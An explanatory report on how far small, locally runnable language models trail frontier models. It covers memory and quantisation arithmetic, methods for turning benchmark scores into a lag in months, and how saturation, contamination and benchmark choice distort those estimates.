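# Which frontier AI capabilities reach small models quickly, and which lag behind

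## What counts as a small model, the frontier and a lag

Large language models write text and code by repeatedly predicting the next small piece. The most capable ones run in data centres, and their owners sell access over the internet. Several companies also publish models small enough to run on a laptop, a gaming graphics card or a phone. *What a Local LLM Can Do in 2026* (Lasn, 2026) describes the appeal of such a model, which runs from a file on the user's disk with no internet connection and no bill for each use. It is weaker than the best models in the data centres, but the gap is wider for some tasks than for others. Anyone deciding whether to use one needs to know how far it is behind the frontier, and at which tasks.

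### Tokens, parameters and training

A token is a word or part of a word. Models read and write in tokens, and developers also measure training data in them. Thinking Machines, Mira Murati's US start-up, trained its model Inkling on 45 trillion tokens of text, images, audio and video, as Willison reports in *Inkling* (2026).

Parameters are the numbers a model stores, and training sets their values. A dense model uses every parameter to process every token. A mixture-of-experts model splits most of its parameters into blocks and sends each token through only a few of them, so it has both a total parameter count and a smaller active count. Inkling has 975 billion parameters in total and 41 billion active. The model needs enough memory to hold all its parameters because the next token may go to any block, while its speed depends more on the active count.

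Training has two broad stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next token across a very large amount of data. The resulting base model can continue a text but does not reliably follow instructions. Post-training then uses worked examples and rewards to turn it into an assistant that answers questions, calls other programs or reasons step by step. The difference matters when comparing scores. The Qwen team at the Chinese company Alibaba lists both stages for its Qwen3.8-27B, whereas the Olmicro models from the research institute Ai2 are base models, according to Local Model Watch's *Ai2、小型ハイブリッドモデル群Olmicroをオープン公開* (2026).

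Distillation means training a small student model on the outputs or token probabilities of a stronger teacher. For DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, released in January 2025, the teacher was DeepSeek's R1 and the student was a Qwen model with about 32 billion parameters. Large models are also trained on other models' output. According to Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026), Thinking Machines used data generated by open models, including Kimi K2.5 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, in the final training phase of its model Inkling.

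### How much memory a model needs

Whether a model runs on a given machine is mostly arithmetic. Its parameters have to fit in memory, and the space they take up is:

bytes = parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8

Developers commonly release models with 16 bits per parameter. Quantisation stores each parameter in fewer bits, which shrinks a finished model without rebuilding it, as Kumari explains in *What is Bonsai 27B*. It usually reduces accuracy somewhat.

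Twenty-seven billion parameters is a common size among the stronger small models. PrismML's *Announcing Bonsai 27B* gives file sizes for one model of this size at several levels of compression, though the figures are PrismML's own and the company sells compression. Unsloth's *Qwen3.8-27B* gives the memory to set aside for a 4-bit version of another.

| Bits per parameter | By the rule | Published figure |
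|---|---|---|
| 16 | 54 GB | about 54 GB (PrismML) |
| 4 | 13.5 GB | 18 GB (PrismML); 17 to 19 GB (Unsloth) |
| 1.71 | 5.8 GB | 5.9 GB (PrismML) |
| 1.125 | 3.8 GB | 3.9 GB (PrismML) |

The rule works well at the top and bottom of the table, but in the middle the real file is about a third larger than predicted. That file is 18 gigabytes for 27 billion parameters, or 5.3 bits each. People who make "4-bit" files generally keep some parts of the network at higher precision, and they store scaling factors next to the compressed numbers. Scaling factors also account for PrismML's fractional bit counts. A parameter that can be −1, 0 or 1 carries about 1.585 bits of information, and sharing one 16-bit factor among 128 parameters adds 0.125, for a total of 1.71.

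Labels are a poor guide to a compressed model's size, so the number to check is the size of the actual download. The Decoder's *Bonsai 27B is a full open reasoning model* mentions a "2-bit" build of Qwen3.6-27B that averages 2.8 bits per parameter. The post *we quantized Qwen3.8-27B and compared it with community GGUFs* (GGUF is a file format for compressed models) describes 16 files ranging from 28.9 GB down to 8.5 GB. The smallest has a "1" in its name but uses roughly 2.5 bits per parameter. A vendor's stated size can also be too low. The Decoder found in PrismML's white paper that the 5.9 GB version of Bonsai 27B shipped at about 7.2 GB for one popular program and 8.49 GB for another.

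A running model needs working memory on top of this, mostly for a cache of intermediate results that grows with the length of the text being processed. A model whose file barely fits in memory will therefore load but fail on a long document.

### What fits on which machine

For measuring a lag, a small model is one with up to about 40 billion total parameters, a limit set by what fits on a 32 GB gaming card. A realistic 4-bit file uses 5.3 bits per parameter, so 40 billion parameters take nearly 27 GB and leave about 5 GB for working memory. The research institute Epoch AI draws the boundary in much the same place. It counts models that run on a single Nvidia RTX 5090, which also has 32 GB, and the largest in its list have 33 billion parameters.

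No single ranking covers phones, laptops and graphics cards, so the table below lists the models that developers and testers were recommending for each by the start of December 2026.

| Machine | Room for a model | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Phone with 12 GB | About 6 GB | 1-bit Bonsai 27B (July 2026); Bonsai 2 in 2B, 4B and 9B sizes (October 2026); Gemma 4 E2B and E4B (in use November 2026) |
| Laptop with 16 GB | Whatever the system and open programs leave | Gemma 4 E4B (in use November 2026); Ternary Bonsai 2.5 27B (November 2026) |
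| Graphics card with 32 GB | Most of the 32 GB | Qwen3.8-27B (August 2026); Muse Glimmer-30B (August 2026); Inkling 2 Mini (November 2026); Gemma 4 31B and 26B A4B (in use November 2026) |

Phones limit model size the most, because the operating system withholds much of the memory. PrismML says one app can use about 6 GB on a 12 GB iPhone, and its 3.9 GB model has to share that with its own cache. Most phone models are smaller to begin with. On 15 October PrismML (2026) added versions with 2, 4 and 9 billion parameters to its Bonsai 2 family, all compressed from Alibaba's Qwen3.5. Google's Gemma 4 includes two phone-sized models, "Effective 2B" and "Effective 4B". HotHardware's *Google's Gemma 4 Open Models Target On-Device AI From Phones To GPUs* could not establish exactly what "effective" means, so the names may not give the total parameter count.

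How much memory a model can use on a 16 GB laptop depends on what else is open. Lasn ran three sizes of Gemma 4 on a MacBook with 36 GB, and even there he had to abandon part of the testing for the two larger ones because other jobs had left only 6 to 11 GB free. He recommends the E4B for a 16 GB Mac. The main alternative is a larger model that has been compressed more heavily. PrismML's *Introducing Ternary Bonsai 2.5 27B*, of 24 November, announced a 5.9 GB version of Qwen3.8-27B. It also runs on iPhones, according to IT之家's *约 1/9 体积保留 93.7% 编程能力*, but it would take up 5.9 GB of the roughly 6 GB available there, leaving almost nothing for the cache, so it seems better suited to a laptop.

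A 32 GB card can hold the strongest models that still count as small if they are compressed. HotHardware says the uncompressed Gemma 4 31B needs an 80 GB data-centre card. Its 31 billion parameters take up 62 GB at 16 bits each. Dent (2026) reported in *Meta's 'open source' Muse Glimmer model can run on a single computer* that Meta released Muse Glimmer on 10 August as a model that can run on a single computer. Qwen lists it at 30 billion parameters.

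The newest of the group, Inkling 2 Mini, has 26.4 billion parameters, of which 3.4 billion are active. Unusually, it passes each token through some of its layers three times. IT之家's *TML 发布循环 Transformer 模型 Inkling 2 Mini，多项表现在 100B 以内领先* counts 5.4 billion active parameters per token when the repeats are included. It dates the release to 20 November, while Xataka gives 5 November. Xataka also reports that the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis places the model level with Qwen3.8-27B on an index that combines many tests into a single score. Both models take up around 20 GB of memory, but Inkling 2 Mini is about four times faster.

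### Small, open-weight and cheaper models

News stories about models "catching up" often run together three comparisons that have little to do with each other.

For a laptop owner, the comparison that matters is between small models and the frontier, not between open-weight and closed models. Anyone can download an open-weight model's parameters, but the model may be any size. Moonshot's Kimi K3 is open-weight and has 2.8 trillion parameters, which take up 1.4 terabytes, as Park (2026) notes in *Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities Are Real*. This is the size the rule gives at 4 bits. Just holding the file would take 44 graphics cards with 32 GB each, and the model is about a hundred times the size of Qwen3.8-27B. When Kimi K3 matches a closed model, a company with its own servers can benefit, but a laptop owner still can't run it.

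The remaining comparison is between a developer's flagship and its smaller sibling, a cheaper closed model whose size the developer has not published. Examples from November 2026 include Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna and Meta's Muse Ember. Meta describes Muse Ember as its smallest model, and ETV Bharat's *From Wearable Agent To Heavy Coding* (2026) reports its price (10 cents per million tokens read, 50 cents per million written) but no parameter count. A low price suggests a modest model, but it also reflects efficient servers and commercial strategy. Muse Ember can't be downloaded, so nobody outside Meta can tell whether it would fit on a gaming card. How close a sibling comes to its flagship is useful to know when choosing a subscription, but it is weak evidence about what models can do on home hardware.

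Model names add to the confusion about what counts as small. Thinking Machines' *Inkling-Small Model Card* lists 276 billion total parameters, of which 12 billion are active. The model would need about 138 GB at 4 bits. Its successor, Inkling 2 Small, has 594 billion parameters, according to Razzaq's *Thinking Machines Releases Inkling 2 Small, a 594B MoE With 17B Active*. Mistral Small 3 has 24 billion and fits on a gaming card. Active parameter counts can also mislead, since 12 billion sounds small enough for a laptop, but Inkling-Small's inactive parameters take up memory too.

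### The frontier and the lag

The frontier is the best score that any model had reached on a given test by a given date. The leading model can differ from test to test, so measuring how far a small model is behind the frontier requires naming the test. In a table that Epoch AI compiled in August 2025, xAI's Grok 4 had the top score on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, with 87 per cent against 85 for OpenAI's GPT-5. On the Artificial Analysis composite index, GPT-5 was ahead by 69 to 68.

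A lag is the time from when a frontier model first reaches a given level on a test to when a small model first does. Open-weight models have a separate lag, measured the same way, which may be longer or shorter.

Qwen's published results for Qwen3.8-27B show how much the choice of test matters. Qwen compared the model with Anthropic's far more expensive Claude Opus 4.6. On LiveCodeBench, a test of competitive programming, the small model scored 90.3 and Opus scored 88.8. On Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions from many academic fields, the small model scored 30.8 and Opus scored 40.0. Qwen was reporting on its own product, and not all of its comparisons are like for like. On one software-engineering test, it corrected faulty tasks and reran the other models but kept the officially reported score for Opus. Opus 4.6 was also no longer the frontier by then, since the same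 document cites Anthropic's documentation for Opus 4.7. Even so, test conditions alone can't easily explain why the small model led on programming but trailed on academic questions.

A lag depends on both the model and the test. The same small model can be close behind the frontier at contest mathematics and far behind at recalling obscure facts, and for some abilities nobody may have run the tests needed to measure the lag. The questions to ask about any small model are how long its lag is for each thing its owner wants it to do, how good the evidence for that figure is, and why some abilities reach small models so much sooner than others.

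## Turning benchmark scores into a lag in months

Analysts can turn scores into a lag in several ways, and their estimates from the same data can differ by months. The simplest method compares the release dates of models with similar scores on one test. Others fit trend lines to many models, or combine many tests into one scale before comparing dates.

### Crossing a threshold on one test

For any score s, the lag is one release date subtracted from another:

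lag(s) = date the first small model reached s − date the first frontier model reached s

The scores Epoch AI collected in August 2025 for GPQA Diamond, a graduate-level science test, are complete enough for a worked example. The thresholds below are five percentage points apart, and every model in the third column has fewer than 40 billion parameters.

| Score | First frontier model | First small model | Lag in months |
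|---|---|---|---|
| 35% | Claude 2 (July 2023) | Gemma 2 27B (June 2024) | 11.5 |
| 40% | GPT-4 Preview (November 2023) | Qwen2.5 32B (September 2024) | 10.4 |
| 45% | Claude 3 Opus (February 2024) | Qwen2.5 32B (September 2024) | 6.6 |
| 50% | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) | QwQ-32B-Preview (November 2024) | 5.3 |
| 55% | o1-mini (September 2024) | QwQ-32B-Preview (November 2024) | 2.5 |
| 60% | o1-mini (September 2024) | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B (January 2025) | 4.3 |
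| 65% | o1 (December 2024) | EXAONE-Deep-32B (March 2025) | 3.4 |
| 70% | o1 (December 2024) | EXAONE 4.0 32B (July 2025) | 7.3 |
| 75% | o1 (December 2024) | None by 5 August 2025 | At least 8 |

The eight completed lags average 6.4 months but range from 2.5 to 11.5. Some of that variation arises because the best score rises in jumps. OpenAI's o1 raised it from 62 to 75 per cent in one release, so the lags for three thresholds start on the same day and those three rows are not independent evidence.

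Luck also affects which model crosses a threshold first. A model whose true ability is 58 per cent has roughly a 30 per cent chance of scoring at least 60 per cent on a 200-question test. If five equally good models take the test, the chance that at least one of them does so is over 80 per cent. The first model to cross a threshold therefore tends to have scored above its true ability, which makes the crossing date too early. This error lengthens the lag when it affects the frontier date and shortens it when it affects the small-model date. The errors roughly cancel if testers try similar numbers of models from both groups, but many benchmarks cover one group far better than the other. EXAONE-Deep-32B, from the Korean company LG, passed the 65 per cent threshold by only 1.1 points. Without it, the first small model to pass would be Qwen3-32B, and the lag would rise from 3.4 months to 4.8.

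### Looking backward and looking forward

The 7.3 months between o1 and EXAONE 4.0 is both a backward-looking and a forward-looking lag. A backward-looking lag starts from the small model and measures how long before July 2025 the frontier had reached the same level. A forward-looking lag starts from the frontier model and measures how long after December 2024 small models took to reach its level. For a completed pair, the two lags are equal and only the date attached to them differs.

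In August 2025, anyone could calculate the backward-looking lag of the best small model, but not the forward-looking lag of Grok 4, which had just scored 87 per cent, because no small model had come close to that score. Most people deciding whether to wait for a small model want the forward-looking lag, but the published estimates are backward-looking.

Thresholds that no small model has crossed yet can distort the average lag. By August 2025, small models had matched o1 at 65 and 70 per cent, after an average of 5.4 months, but not at 75 per cent, where eight months had passed. Counting that threshold as exactly eight months raises the average to 6.2, and the true figure must be higher. Dropping uncrossed thresholds leaves only the gaps that closed fast. It is safer to report their lags as minimum values, as in the last row of the table.

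Backward-looking lags avoid this problem because they use only crossings that have happened. But they rise by a day each day until a better small model comes out, then drop suddenly. A lag measured on release day will therefore be shorter than one averaged over the following months.

### Epoch's estimate for gaming cards

Epoch AI based its main estimate of the small-model lag on trend lines rather than individual crossings. For each of four measures, it fitted one straight line through the best frontier scores over time and another through the best scores of models that fit on a gaming graphics card, then took the average distance between the lines.

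| Measure | What it covers | Average lag in months |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science questions | 7.4 |
| MMLU-Pro | Broad academic knowledge and reasoning | 7.3 |
| LM Arena | Users' votes between two models' answers | 12.4 |
| Artificial Analysis index | Composite of several tests | 6.3 |

This is the source of the widely repeated claim that home hardware is 6 to 12 months behind the frontier. Unlike most published lags, it is specific to small models. The four figures aren't fully independent, though, because the Artificial Analysis index includes both GPQA Diamond and MMLU-Pro.

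The LM Arena lag of 12.4 months is the longest, but it is an average over a period when the gap was closing. Small models were gaining 125 rating points a year and frontier models 80. By the end of July 2025, the best small model, Qwen3 30B-A3B-2507, had a rating of 1,382, a level the frontier had first passed with o1 less than eight months before. By then, the average overstated the lag of the latest small models on that test.

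Epoch also raised its size limit from 28 billion parameters for the older RTX 4090 card to 40 billion for the RTX 5090, so some of the progress came from a card with more memory. The 40-billion limit assumes a text of about 8,000 tokens, whose cache takes up 6.6 GiB (a GiB is slightly more than a gigabyte). Epoch notes that models which reason at length can average 20,000 tokens per answer, which would increase the cache to 15 GiB. By the same arithmetic, the largest model that fits would have about 25 billion parameters, unless the user compresses the cache. Several of the small models with the best scores were reasoning models of 30 billion parameters or more, so some of them may have needed more memory than the estimate allows.

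Epoch AI warned that developers are more likely to tune small open models for particular benchmarks, so the lag in everyday use may be somewhat longer. The data are also more than a year old. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* restated the finding in December 2025 as a lag of a year or less but did not update the measurements.

### Matching models on a composite index

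Most benchmarks reach their ceiling within one to three years, according to Epoch AI's *Interpreting ECI*, and after that they cannot separate a good model from a better one. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) gets around this by combining 41 benchmarks into one score per model (Epoch AI, *Overview*). Models tested on several of these benchmarks link them together, because their scores show which benchmarks are harder.

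The index's units are arbitrary. Epoch AI set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and only differences between models are meaningful. According to Epoch's *FAQ*, when the index launched, a 5-point difference corresponded roughly to a doubling of the length of task a model could complete, as measured by the research organisation METR.

The lag formula barely changes, with the index value taking the place of the test score:

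lag = release date of the small model − date the frontier first reached the same index value

Epoch AI's index scores, based on data from 1 September 2026, include a few small models. Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 35B-A3B came out on 14 April 2026 and scored 145.0. The frontier first reached that level with o3 on 16 April 2025, so the lag was almost exactly 12 months. Google's Gemma 4 31B, released on 2 April 2026, scored 142.4 and was 15.5 months behind. Kimi K2.6, a very large open-weight model released the same month, was 5 months behind. On this single method and dataset, the two small models trailed the frontier by more than twice as long as the large open-weight model did.

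These small-model figures are rough. Epoch gives Qwen 3.6 35B-A3B a 90 per cent interval of 142.1 to 148.1, which translates into a lag of anywhere from 8 to 16 months. A tiny difference in score can also change the lag by months. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b scored 136.81, just above the 136.64 of the company's o1-mini, so the first frontier model to match it was o1, released three months after o1-mini. That gives gpt-oss-20b a lag of 7.6 months. Had it scored 0.2 points lower, its lag would have been 10.7 months. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* acknowledges that Epoch tests frontier models first and has "spottier" coverage of smaller ones.

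### Item response theory

The statistics behind such an index come from exam design, where researchers wanted to compare students who had answered different questions. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, uses a simple version for AI models. It gives each model a capability, θ, and each task a difficulty, δ. The probability that the model solves the task is

p = σ(θ − δ), where σ(x) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−x))

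A model whose capability θ equals a task's difficulty δ solves it half the time. The data show which models solved which tasks, and the fitting procedure finds the values of θ and δ that best explain those results. Taking harder tasks doesn't by itself lower a model's estimated capability, because the procedure accounts for their difficulty.

Under this formula, the odds of success, p ÷ (1 − p), equal e^(θ − δ). Raising θ by a fixed amount therefore multiplies the odds by the same factor on every task. CAISI scales θ so that every 200 points triple the odds. If one model solves a task half the time, its odds are 1 to 1. A model 200 points higher has odds of 3 to 1 and solves the task 75 per cent of the time. Another 200 points raise the odds to 9 to 1, or 90 per cent.

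CAISI converts capability into months by plotting θ against release date, fitting one line to the leading US models and another to the leading Chinese models, and comparing the two. In May 2026 it estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro, a large open-weight model, was about 8 months behind the leading US models. That analysis used 35 models and 16 benchmarks. Hacking, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics each counted for a fifth of the result, regardless of a particular user's needs. The analysis compares countries and doesn't directly measure the lag for models that fit on a laptop.

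The ECI applies the same idea to whole benchmarks instead of single tasks. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the fit estimates a capability C for each model, and a difficulty D and slope α for each benchmark. The expected score is σ(α(C − D)), so benchmarks with a larger α separate strong models from weak ones more sharply. The paper behind the index, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), uses the scale to compare models, forecast capabilities and look for sudden accelerations.

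### Why the same gap can be four months or seven

Epoch has used the ECI to estimate the lag of open-weight models twice. Both estimates cover models of any size.

| | October 2025 | May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Period covered | January 2023 to October 2025 | 1 January to 28 May 2026 |
| Average lag | 3.5 months (90% interval 1.1 to 5.3) | 4 months |
| Average gap in index points | 7 (90% interval 0 to 14) | 8 (90% interval 7 to 11) |

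The May figures look inconsistent with Epoch's own estimate of how fast the frontier moves. Epoch AI puts that at 14 index points a year since September 2024. At that pace, covering 8 points takes

8 ÷ 14 × 12 = 6.9 months

Even at 15 points a year, gaining 8 points would take 6.4 months. Epoch also described 8 points as similar to the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which came out 8.5 months apart.

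Most of the discrepancy comes from how Epoch decides that an open model has caught up. Because index scores are uncertain, Jack Edwards and Luke Emberson of Epoch AI randomly resampled the benchmark results many times and refitted the index each time. For each day in the period, they compared the best open model with past frontier models, and counted it as level with one if it scored higher in at least 5 per cent of the refits. When they instead required the open model's best-estimate score to be higher, the average lag rose from four months to six.

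In the May data, for example, Kimi K2.6 had an index of 151.6, just under 8 points behind GPT-5.5 Pro at 159.4. The first frontier model to score higher than Kimi was Gemini 3 Pro, at 153.5, which came out on 18 November 2025. Measured from then to 28 May, the lag is 6.3 months. But Gemini 3 Pro was less than 2 points ahead of Kimi, and GPT-5.2 Pro, at 154.2, was less than 3 points ahead. If the refits could not separate Kimi from either of them, the frontier was not clearly ahead until GPT-5.3 Codex came out on 5 February 2026, which makes the lag 3.7 months.

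The three readings measure different things. Dividing points by pace gives the time the frontier needs to cover the gap at its usual speed. The six-month figure measures how long ago the frontier passed the open model's best-estimate level. The four-month figure is closer to the shortest lag consistent with the data. It shrinks as scores get noisier, because noise makes it harder to show that one model beats another. Applying the 5 per cent rule to small models, which have patchier test coverage, would therefore make them look closer to the frontier only because their scores are less certain. For most purposes, six months is the better summary of Epoch's May data.

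The rise in Epoch AI's estimate from three months in October to four in May is also weak evidence that open models are falling further behind, though Epoch describes the gap as slightly larger. The interval around the October estimate easily includes four months. Epoch also changed its method, averaging the lag across index values in October and across days in May. The lag swung widely during the earlier period, and at one point in 2024 Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1-405B was level with the best closed model. Both estimates may be too low, because developers do not always release their strongest models and open models tend to do worse on private tests.

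The September 2026 data allow a rough update. Their best open-weight model is Kimi K3, released on 16 July with an index of 157.3. The frontier first passed that score on 5 March with GPT-5.4 Pro, so the lag was 4.4 months when Kimi K3 came out. By 1 September no open model in the data had overtaken Kimi K3, and the lag had grown to 5.9 months. Epoch AI's own next estimate, dated 16 October and listed in its *Open-weight models*, puts open models 6 to 7 months behind, but only in hacking and related skills.

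## How the choice of benchmark changes the estimate

The estimated lag can double or disappear when the same models are compared on a different benchmark. Moonshot AI released Kimi K2 Thinking, a very large open-weight model, on 6 November 2025, three months after OpenAI released GPT-5. When CAISI tested both, Kimi scored 93.1 per cent on the SMT 2025 mathematics competition and GPT-5 scored 91.8, so Kimi had no measurable lag behind GPT-5 on that test. On Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, Kimi scored 40.0 and GPT-5 scored 73.5. Kimi also scored below Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, which came out in May 2025 and scored 46.9, so its lag on hacking was more than five months.

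Most of the evidence on this problem comes from large open-weight models, because testers evaluate them more thoroughly than small ones. A test can mislead in the same ways for both.

### Public and private tests

In a 2026 analysis of 17 benchmarks, researchers measured how long open-weight models of any size took to match closed ones. They compared the dates when each group reached the same score thresholds, which gave them about 110 data points. Open models were 4 to 6 months behind on the nine public benchmarks and 8 to 10 months behind on the eight private ones, whose questions the testers don't publish.

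The most likely explanation is that developers of open models train, deliberately or not, on public test questions or close imitations of them. But the researchers pointed out several weaknesses in their data, some of which would exaggerate the difference.

Hosting faults may lower open models' scores, mostly on private tests. Testers who want to keep their questions secret often run open models through outside companies that promise not to store any data, and a fault in such a company's setup can make a model slightly worse without anyone noticing. Closed developers may also have had an advantage on some private tests. OpenAI had access to FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and ARC-AGI puzzles may have leaked through the services that run closed models.

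Another problem with the public scores is that many come from the developers themselves. For GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, about 70 per cent of the scores came from developers' technical reports. This matters more for the 2023 and 2024 estimates than for the latest ones.

The private tests also cover different skills. All three benchmarks that the researchers classed as reasoning were private. Open models may be worse at unfamiliar puzzles, which would make the lag on private tests longer even if no developer had trained on a test. Separating the two explanations would require pairs of tests that measure the same skill, one public and one private.

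The researchers found that the lag was shortest around January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, and had grown since on both kinds of test. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) used different tests and reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They split the history of language models into three eras and chose four benchmarks for each. In the reasoning era, open models needed 8.5 months to match the first leading closed model. In the current era of agents, which carry out tasks over many steps, Kimi K2.6 passed Claude Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months and GLM-5.2 passed GPT-5.2 after 6 months. They concluded that open models catch up twice as fast in each new era.

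That trend rests on three eras and covers only how long open models take to pass each era's first leader. It leaves out how far the frontier moves in the meantime, so both findings can be true. Cloutier and his co-authors also had reason to distrust their ranking, because Kimi K3 beat Claude Fable 5 on it, yet they still preferred Fable for their daily work. They attributed the mismatch partly to Anthropic's better software and partly to how easily developers can build training exercises that resemble public tests.

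### DeepSeek V4 Pro, two months behind or eight

The estimated lag for DeepSeek V4 Pro, a large open-weight model, depends on who chose the benchmarks. On the benchmarks in DeepSeek's own report, it was roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which had come out about two months earlier. On CAISI's benchmarks, it performed more like GPT-5, which had come out about eight months earlier.

CAISI's results show where the other six months came from. The last column is for GPT-5.4 mini, a smaller version of GPT-5.4 that CAISI included to compare costs.

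| Test | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 100% | 92% | 97% | 90% |
| PUMaC 2024 (mathematics) | 96% | 95% | 96% | 93% |
| SMT 2025 (mathematics) | 99% | 94% | 96% | 92% |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 96% | 91% | 90% | 87% |
| FrontierScience (science) | 79% | 72% | 74% | 74% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 81% | 79% | 74% | 73% |
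| PortBench (translating programs) | 78% | 60% | 44% | 41% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles) | 79% | 63% | 46% | No score |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking) | 71% | 46% | 32% | 32% |
| Estimated capability | 1260 | 999 | 800 | 749 |

DeepSeek V4 Pro beat Opus 4.6 on all three mathematics tests and on FrontierScience. It was far behind on PortBench, ARC-AGI-2 and the hacking challenges, none of which appeared in DeepSeek's report. The first six rows of the table alone would support DeepSeek's account, while the next three alone would support CAISI's.

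Outsiders can't check all of CAISI's estimate. CAISI built PortBench itself and has published neither the tasks nor a full description, though it has promised a description. The ARC-AGI-2 questions are also secret. DeepSeek's hacking score is partly inferred, because CAISI ran only some of the challenges. CAISI is also a US government body judging a Chinese company's product, so some readers will want independent evidence.

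CAISI fixed its list of benchmarks in advance, so it could not have dropped the ones on which DeepSeek did well. It also ran the model with DeepSeek's recommended settings and reproduced the company's own score on GPQA Diamond, so the low scores are unlikely to have come from a hosting fault, which is a concern for other testers.

Reproducing a score on a question-and-answer test does less to validate the tests in which a model works as an agent. In those tests, CAISI chose its own agent software and capped the number of tokens. It says such differences probably explain why its SWE-bench Verified scores tend to be lower than other testers'. The caps applied to every model, but they could lower the score of a model that needs more tokens to finish a task. CAISI's estimate of eight months is still more believable than DeepSeek's estimate of two, because DeepSeek could choose its benchmarks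 after seeing the results. CAISI's estimate also agrees with the 8 to 10 months from the 17-benchmark analysis, although the two aren't fully independent because both include ARC-AGI-2.

### How far GPT-5.4 mini trails on each test

GPT-5.4 mini's results are the closest thing in CAISI's table to evidence about small models, but only loosely, since its size is unpublished.

Percentage points are a poor way to compare gaps across tests, because going from 93 to 96 per cent removes nearly half of the remaining errors, while going from 50 to 53 removes only 6 per cent of them. Odds, the ratio of correct to incorrect answers, account for this better. On PUMaC, GPT-5.4 mini's score of 93 per cent gives odds of 93 ÷ 7, or 13.3, and GPT-5.5's score of 96 per cent gives odds of 96 ÷ 4, or 24, which is 1.8 times as high.

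| Test | Odds for GPT-5.4 mini | Odds for GPT-5.5 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 2.7 | 4.3 | 1.6 |
| PUMaC 2024 | 13.3 | 24.0 | 1.8 |
| PortBench | 0.69 | 3.5 | 5.1 |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | 0.47 | 2.4 | 5.2 |

Under CAISI's item response model, that ratio should be the same on every task. But it is about three times as large on PortBench as on SWE-bench Verified, although both test programming. A difference in difficulty alone shouldn't cause this. Either the mini model is weaker at the skills PortBench requires, or something has raised its score on SWE-bench Verified, which is public. Calculating the ratio for every available test is a quick way to find tests with inconsistent results.

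The ratios are rough, though, because they come from average scores. Suppose a model solves 90 per cent of the easy half of a test and 10 per cent of the hard half, for an average of 50 per cent. A better model with three times the odds of solving each task would solve 96 per cent of the easy half and 25 per cent of the hard half, for an average of 61 per cent. The odds at 61 per cent are only about 1.5 times the odds at 50 per cent, so the averages give about half the true ratio.

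The same thing seems to happen in CAISI's data. Its capability estimates for the two models are 511 points apart, so GPT-5.5's odds of solving any given task are about 17 times the other model's. None of the four ratios is close to 17. PortBench also gives partial credit, so its percentage is not strictly a share of tasks solved.

Ratios are least reliable when a score approaches 100 per cent. On SMT 2025, GPT-5.5 scored 99 per cent and the mini 92, a ratio of 8.6. A published 99 could be anything from 98.5 to just under 99.5, and that rounding alone could put the ratio anywhere from about 6 to 17. On OTIS-AIME 2025, GPT-5.5 scored 100 per cent, so the ratio is undefined.

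### Saturation

A test is saturated when the best models score so close to the maximum that it can't distinguish between them. All four models in CAISI's table scored between 90 and 100 per cent on OTIS-AIME 2025, while their hacking scores ranged from 32 to 71. Luck and mistakes in the answer key cause much of the difference between the top scores on a saturated test. If 3 per cent of the official answers are wrong, a model that answers every question correctly will score 97 per cent.

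A saturated benchmark makes small models look closer to the frontier than they are. Frontier models keep improving after they reach the top score, but their scores can't rise, so any small model that reaches the top appears to have caught up. The lag in months is slightly more robust than the gap in points, because it depends on when frontier models first reached a given score. But once small models also reach the top, the benchmark has no higher score at which to measure the lag.

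Testers have been retiring saturated benchmarks quickly. *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks* reports that Artificial Analysis dropped MMLU-Pro, LiveCodeBench and the AIME 2025 mathematics competition from its composite index at the start of 2026 because the best models had largely mastered them. The company removed IFBench, a test of following instructions, in June for the same reason, and GPQA Diamond followed in September (Artificial Analysis, 2026). Several of these are the tests on which small models look best. Qwen3.8-27B beat Claude Opus 4.6 on LiveCodeBench seven months after Artificial Analysis had dropped that test.

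### Contamination

A test is contaminated when its questions or answers were in a model's training data. The model can then recall an answer instead of working it out. A small model that does this crosses a threshold too early, which makes its lag look shorter than it is.

In *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025), Mingqi Wu and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small model with about 7 billion parameters, the first 60 per cent of each question in MATH-500, a public set of competition problems. The model reproduced the rest of the question exactly in about 55 per cent of cases. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, which is about the same size, did so in about 4 per cent. On problems published after Qwen2.5 came out, Qwen's model completed none of the questions. This is strong evidence that it had memorised much of MATH-500, though it doesn't show how many of its correct answers depended on memorisation.

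Training on exercises that closely resemble a test is harder to detect than training on the test itself, because no question has leaked. A model that has practised on thousands of contest problems is better at contest problems, so its score is misleading only when someone takes it as a sign of broader ability.

The best protection is a held-out benchmark, whose questions are not public. In September Artificial Analysis doubled the weight of held-out material in its index to 40 per cent, with the stated aim of making the index harder to game. Held-out tests can still leak over time, because testing a closed model means sending the questions to its developer's servers.

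### When an index changes its tests

A composite index reduces the influence of any one bad test, but its scores can change whenever its publisher swaps or re-weights the tests. Artificial Analysis' *Inkling Small lands within a point of Inkling* (2026) gave Thinking Machines' Inkling Small a score of 40 on 30 July 2026. By November, Artificial Analysis' *Inkling Small* listed the model at 13, or 10 at its "high" effort setting, although the model had not become any worse.

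The version history in Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* explains most of what happened.

| Version | In use | Main changes | Frontier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | September to December 2025 | Added two agent tests | 73 |
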